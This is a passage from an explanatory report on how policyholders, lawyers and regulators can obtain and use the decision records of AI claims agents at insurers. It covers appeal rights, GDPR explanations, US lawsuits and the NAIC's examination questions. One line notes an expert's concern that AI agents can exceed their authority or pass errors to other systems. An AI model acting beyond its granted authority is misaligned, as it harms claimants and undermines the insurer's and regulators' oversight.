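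The patient has 180 days to appeal. Someone other than the first reviewer or that reviewer's subordinate must decide the appeal, without deferring to the first decision. If the question is medical, that person must consult a suitable health professional. The plan generally has 72 hours to decide an appeal about urgent care, 30 days for care the patient hasn't yet had, and 60 days for care already given.

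The patient can also get free copies of all documents relevant to the claim. Under the rules, a document is relevant if the plan considered or generated it while making the decision, even if nobody relied on it. On a plain reading, this covers the agent's summary and the replies from its tools. Regulators wrote the definition long before AI agents existed, so a plan might argue that the full log is a technical record and not part of the claim.

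This request is worth making during the appeal because, if the patient later sues, the court often looks only at the material the plan had when it decided. A physiotherapist's letter sent in time becomes part of that material, but one sent a year later may not.

After losing the internal appeal, the patient usually has four months to request an external review by an independent organisation. The reviewer must decide within 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and its decision binds the insurer. But external review mainly covers refusals that involve medical judgment. The patient can request one if the agent records the scan as "not necessary", but may first have to argue that the refusal involved medical judgment if the agent records it as "excluded by the plan". A clinician should therefore check the category as well as the refusal, because the agent's choice of category can remove a right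 of appeal without anyone noticing.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The homeowner in Cologne can also use the GDPR. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them and, for decisions covered by Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer's finances were too weak according to Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

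The Court held that the customer could ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a form they could understand. Sending a complex formula wouldn't be enough. A company might meet the duty by showing how far different data would have changed the result.

The insurer could explain the mould deduction using its counterfactual tests, by telling the homeowner how much less often the agent deducted money when the dark patches or the word "musty" were removed. The agent's own explanation would be a weaker answer because it is less reliable. A general account of how the photo model works wouldn't be enough, because it isn't about this homeowner's photographs.

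The vendor can't block the request simply by calling its model a trade secret. If the vendor objects, the company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the vendor's interest against the customer's.

The main weakness of this right is that it clearly applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. If an adjuster approved the €1,800 deduction, the insurer can say that a person decided. The homeowner can reply, citing the SCHUFA ruling, that the adjuster only confirmed the agent's result. But to prove this, they would need the approval record, which is part of what they are asking for.

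Under EU law, policyholders have a right to a copy of their data whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a dispute between a life insurer and its customer, that this right can extend to a company's internal notes about the person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records to sue the dentist didn't have to justify the request. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal could weaken the right by letting companies refuse requests that abuse it for purposes other than protecting personal data. An insurer might claim that a homeowner seeking €1,800 is abusing the right in this way.

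Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. A person affected by certain decisions can ask the company that used the AI system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even if a person made the final decision. It covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it could help someone whose health insurance became more expensive but not someone whose home insurance claim was cut. It will probably have little effect on insurers before the postponed rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

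### What the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna turn on

The two best-known US cases about software and refused claims concern health insurers, and neither involves an AI agent. One of them, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is a suit in a Minnesota federal court over UnitedHealth's nH Predict software. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and of good faith because the insurer had told members in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He could therefore consider whether it broke that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards for care. He also excused the families from first completing Medicare's long appeals process.

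A judge later refused UnitedHealth's request to limit discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The families need those documents more than a description of the tool, because their case depends on how employees used the predictions. They can show this only with training material, targets and the records of individual patients.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns the PxDx denials that doctors signed in batches. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue. The plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna's process didn't meet that term. As of early 2026, neither court had decided whether the allegations were true.

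Both cases depend on a written promise that a person would decide. A typical American home policy says the insurer will "adjust" losses with the customer, which doesn't clearly promise a human adjuster. The burst-pipe homeowner would therefore have to argue that the refusal was wrong or that the insurer handled the claim unreasonably. The record of the decision is more useful for that argument than proof that software made it.

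Under the federal rules, a company must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". If the insurer's contract entitles it to the photo vendor's logs, a judge may treat them as under the insurer's control. Otherwise, the homeowner's lawyer can subpoena the vendor. An insurer must also preserve relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it lets a vendor's routine deletion destroy them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If it meant to keep the records from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the insurer. Small-claims courts have much simpler procedures, so a homeowner there may never get a log.

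A court order can uncover faults that people could not find in their own decision letters, as an older case about public benefits shows. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for disabled adults under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (2017), the court ordered the state to disclose it, and experts then found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of the records meant to support the formula because the data contained errors. A judge ruled the process unconstitutional in 2016.

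### The NAIC's questions for examiners

Examiners can ask for this kind of information without suing. The NAIC has been testing a common set of questions for them, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool). It isn't a certificate, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. States don't have to use it, Iowa commissioner Doug Ommen told Hilton (2025) in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

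Version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August, has four sets of questions, called exhibits. Regulators can start with the first and stop there if an insurer's use of AI seems limited or low-risk.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | What an examiner might learn about the burst-pipe agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: Use of AI | The number of systems and models in each part of the business, and an inventory with risk levels | That claims staff use an agent, a photo model and a fraud score |
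| B: AI programme | Written rules and controls, described in prose or through a checklist | How the insurer judges the agent's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed; whether it tracks complaints caused by AI |
| C: High-risk models | Each model's version, maker, limits, testing and role in decisions | That the photo model is version 7.3, and when someone last tested it |
| D: Data | The source and use of 25 categories of data, from aerial images to weather | That the photo model uses images and the fraud model uses past claims |

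Exhibit B also includes questions about whether a person is in the loop, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. An examiner could follow up on the staffing question by asking how eight adjusters would cope if the agent stopped.

The insurer sets its own criteria for "high risk", so it could rate the photo model as moderate and leave it out of Exhibit C. An examiner could still notice the model in the inventory and ask about it. The insurer has to report inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so it can't call a model safe just because an adjuster approves the result.

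The supplement's definition of materiality is a bigger problem for consumers. Several questions cover only "material" systems, and the supplement defines materiality as the dollar amount that would affect an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. For a large insurer, the $408,000 underpayment in the mould case would probably be well below that amount. An examiner concerned about consumers should set a much lower threshold or ask separately about effects on them, which Exhibit A allows.

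### The pilot and the industry's objections

Twelve states joined the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Hilton reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due to take part and that trade groups were heavily critical. Some states sent the questions as part of a planned examination, and others as a separate questionnaire. NAIC's minutes show that at least one state had reached Exhibit C by June.

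Insurers complained mainly that the questions were too broad and vague. Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wanted clearer definitions and a narrower scope, and asked whether the tool would cover simple predictive models and fixed rules. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, said some companies preferred the definition of AI used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Wilson-Bilik added that some questions meant for financial examinations seemed to be about consumer protection, and that the tool sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably.

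Her last point matters for agents. The burst-pipe agent combines a language model, two vendors' models and a policy check. One insurer might list it as a single system and another as three models, so their answers to Exhibit A wouldn't be comparable. Wilson-Bilik also thought the tool might need to address agents specifically, since they can exceed their authority or pass errors to other systems.

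Version 5.0 reflects some of this criticism. It defines an AI model separately from an AI system, adds a definition of agentic AI and explains materiality. It also covers older statistical methods, with a separate column for generalised linear models, and includes a warning that these models can discriminate unfairly too. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the September changes as a broadening of the pilot.

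The NAIC planned two more drafts after version 5.0 and hoped to adopt the second at its autumn meeting. That meeting was under way by 15 November, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Washington state Insurance Commissioner Kuderer elected chair* (2026), but in early December it was still unclear whether members had adopted the supplement.

Insurance Journal reports that a California workshop on 15 December will cover human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology, and that responses to the state's survey of insurers are due by 30 December. The state will then decide whether consumers need more protection.

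### What inspecting claim files adds

Version 5.0 has no question requesting the record of a single decision. Either of the later drafts could have added one. The closest questions are about how the company finds errors and makes a model's decisions explainable, and an insurer could answer both with a well-written policy document. But in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best advised the same regulators that the evidence for agents has to be more concrete and include whether the company logs actions so that it can reconstruct them.

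The gap is partly deliberate, because the supplement tells examiners to keep treating the NAIC's existing handbooks as authoritative. Examiners already sample claim files under the Market Regulation Handbook and check whether the insurer investigated each claim, applied the policy correctly and documented what it did. They generally treat a claims-handling error rate above 7% as a sign of a wider problem.

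The choice of files makes a large difference. Suppose the insurer handled 25,000 water claims in a year, including the 340 wrong mould deductions. In a random sample of 100, an examiner would expect to see one or two of them:

100 × 340 ÷ 25,000 = 1.4

That is well below 7%. If the examiner sampled only refused claims, there would be none, because the insurer paid part of every one. But if about 3,300 of the year's claims had a mould deduction, a sample of 100 from that group should contain about ten errors:

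100 × 340 ÷ 3,300 = 10.3

The supplement could help the examiner choose that group. Exhibit A would reveal the photo model, and Exhibit C might show that the vendor recently replaced it. The examiner could then ask for claims with mould deductions from before and after the change. The insurer would need to be able to search its claims for deductions, and each file would need to contain the photographs, because an examiner who sees only the word "mould" can't tell whether it is wrong.

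An examiner could also choose three claims and ask the insurer to reconstruct the decisions on them within five working days. That would test the logs, the vendor contracts and the staff at the same time.

### Contesting the $1,800 with and without the record

Suppose two homeowners have identical burst-pipe claims and each loses $1,800. The first gets the full decision record. The second gets the letter, citing "mould, clause 4(c)", and a two-page description of the photo model, which states that the model was right in 94% of tests. The table shows what each homeowner could find out about four possible errors.

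| Error | With the full record | With the letter and the model description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy wording | The agent retrieved the main policy but not its amendment | Can find it by comparing the letter with their own copy of the amendment |
| Bad photo estimate | The model flagged only photographs 2 and 5, with 71% confidence | Can dispute the result, but can't see which photographs caused it or how uncertain it was |
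| Misapplied exclusion | The agent assumed a slow leak and never opened the plumber's report | Can argue about the clause, but has to guess what the agent assumed |
| Rushed approval | The adjuster opened two of six photographs and spent under three minutes on the claim | Can't find it |

**Using the wrong policy wording** is the easiest error to prove. Suppose the amendment restores cover for mould hidden inside a wall if a burst pipe caused it, as many American home policies do. The first homeowner can use the record to show that the amendment was missing. The second can make the same argument from the policy alone, but only if they kept the amendment and noticed that it changes clause 4(c).

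**The photo estimate** is much harder to challenge without the record, and the model description may even discourage the second homeowner from trying. They might reasonably think that "right in 94% of tests" means a 94% chance that their wall has mould. Suppose the model is right about 94% of walls with mould and 94% of walls without it, and that 50 in every 1,000 walls it examines have mould. It correctly flags 47 of those 50, but it also flags 57 of the other 950. Of its 104 findings of mould, only 47 are correct:

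47 ÷ 104 = 45%

So more than half of the mould findings would be wrong, even though the description is accurate. The first homeowner doesn't need this calculation, because they can enlarge photographs 2 and 5, see that the patches are old water stains, and ask for someone to inspect the wall.

**The misapplied exclusion** depends on what the insurer believed about the leak. The record gives the agent's reason as "long-term mould behind the sink", so the first homeowner knows to send proof that the pipe burst suddenly or, better, to point out that the plumber's report was already in the file. The second homeowner might try to prove that the kitchen was clean, which wouldn't address the agent's reason.

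The rushed approval gives the first homeowner a good reason to ask for a second adjuster, though it doesn't prove that the deduction was wrong. In Cologne, it would also support the argument that software made the decision. The letter says only that the claims team reviewed the file.

The second homeowner could still win. They might send a photograph taken before the leak, and a sensible adjuster would pay. The main benefit of the record is that a homeowner doesn't have to guess which evidence would persuade the insurer. It could also spare the insurer a dispute. If photograph 5 plainly shows thick black mould that had been there for years, a homeowner who sees it may decide not to complain.

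### Patterns across many customers

Even the full record of one claim wouldn't reveal that the new photo model had misread 340 walls, because in each file the error looks like an ordinary disagreement about a dark patch. To see the pattern, someone has to compare deductions before and after the vendor's update, including those on claims from customers who never complained.

Discrimination is even harder to detect from one file. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in 2022, Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's automated screening of claims subjected them to more delays and paperwork than white homeowners. The plaintiffs didn't have the insurer's data, so their lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 of its customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers were more likely to report having to send extra documents. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois let one of their claims under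 the Fair Housing Act continue. That gave the homeowners a chance to seek better data, though the ruling didn't establish that the software discriminated.

Whether a difference between groups could be chance depends partly on the number of claims. Suppose the burst-pipe agent deducts money for mould in 12% of claims from poor neighbourhoods and 8% from richer ones. With 50 claims from each, that is six deductions and four. The margin of error on the four-point difference is about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. With 2,000 claims from each, the margin falls to about two points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

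The agent could still be right, because older houses with worse plumbing may have more mould. An examiner would have to take a random sample of claims from poor and richer neighbourhoods, have adjusters judge the original photographs without seeing the agent's answer, and compare how often the agent deducted money from homes they judged to have no mould. If it did so in 6% of those homes in poor neighbourhoods and 2% in richer ones, older plumbing alone wouldn't explain the difference.

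A homeowner can't run this test, and their ombudsman or small-claims judge usually can't either. The insurer can run it at any time, and an examiner or a court can require the data for it. Every claim record has to contain the same searchable fields, including the model version, the amount deducted and the location of the house. The insurer also has to keep the records of claims with no deduction, because neither rate can be calculated without them.
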